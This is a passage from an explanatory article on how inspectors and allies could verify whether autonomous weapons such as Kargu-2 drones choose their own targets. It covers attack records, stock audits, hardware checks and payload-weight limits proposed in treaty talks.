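Outsiders can rarely tell from an attack whether a person chose the target. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 in autonomous use "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". A last-mile drone and one that selects its own target can also have the same airframe, camera and computer. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell the difference only because they recovered wreckage with readable files. An army that knows about the case will presumably encrypt such files in future.

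An army that wanted to prove it was keeping to the distinction could record the following for every attack:

- the software version and the target profiles loaded before launch
- the picture the operator saw, and when he designated the target
- who authorised fire, and whether anyone could still stop the weapon
- what it hit, as far as anyone could establish afterwards

An armed force would have to store the record of each attack outside the weapon, because many of these weapons destroy themselves, and sign it digitally so that later changes would show. It could also leave out embarrassing attacks, so inspectors would have to count the weapons in stock, compare the number missing with the number of records, and check a random sample of records against wreckage and independent video.

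Inspectors would need to know which categories of target can trigger an attack. Checking whether the software can recognise people would not be enough, because a turret on a bridge ought to recognise them so that it can hold fire when someone is in the way. Inspectors could have people walk in front of the weapon, with its ammunition removed, and see whether it tries to fire.

Hardware is easier to inspect. If a drone has a camera and a computer but no radio or cable, nobody can approve its targets after launch. That is a good reason to examine its software, but it doesn't prove that the drone selects its own targets, because an operator may have chosen a particular building beforehand.

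Russell describes another approach, which supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed at a private meeting in 2019. A treaty could set a minimum weight and explosive payload for such weapons, as an 1868 declaration did when it banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Inspectors could check compliance with scales. These limits would rule out swarms of tiny drones that hunt people, but larger machines could still attack people, and Russell worries that states would come to accept machines deciding whom to kill.

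No army will show its code to an enemy during a war, but an army might show its records to an ally. A government that supplies drones or their software could make access to those records a condition of delivery.
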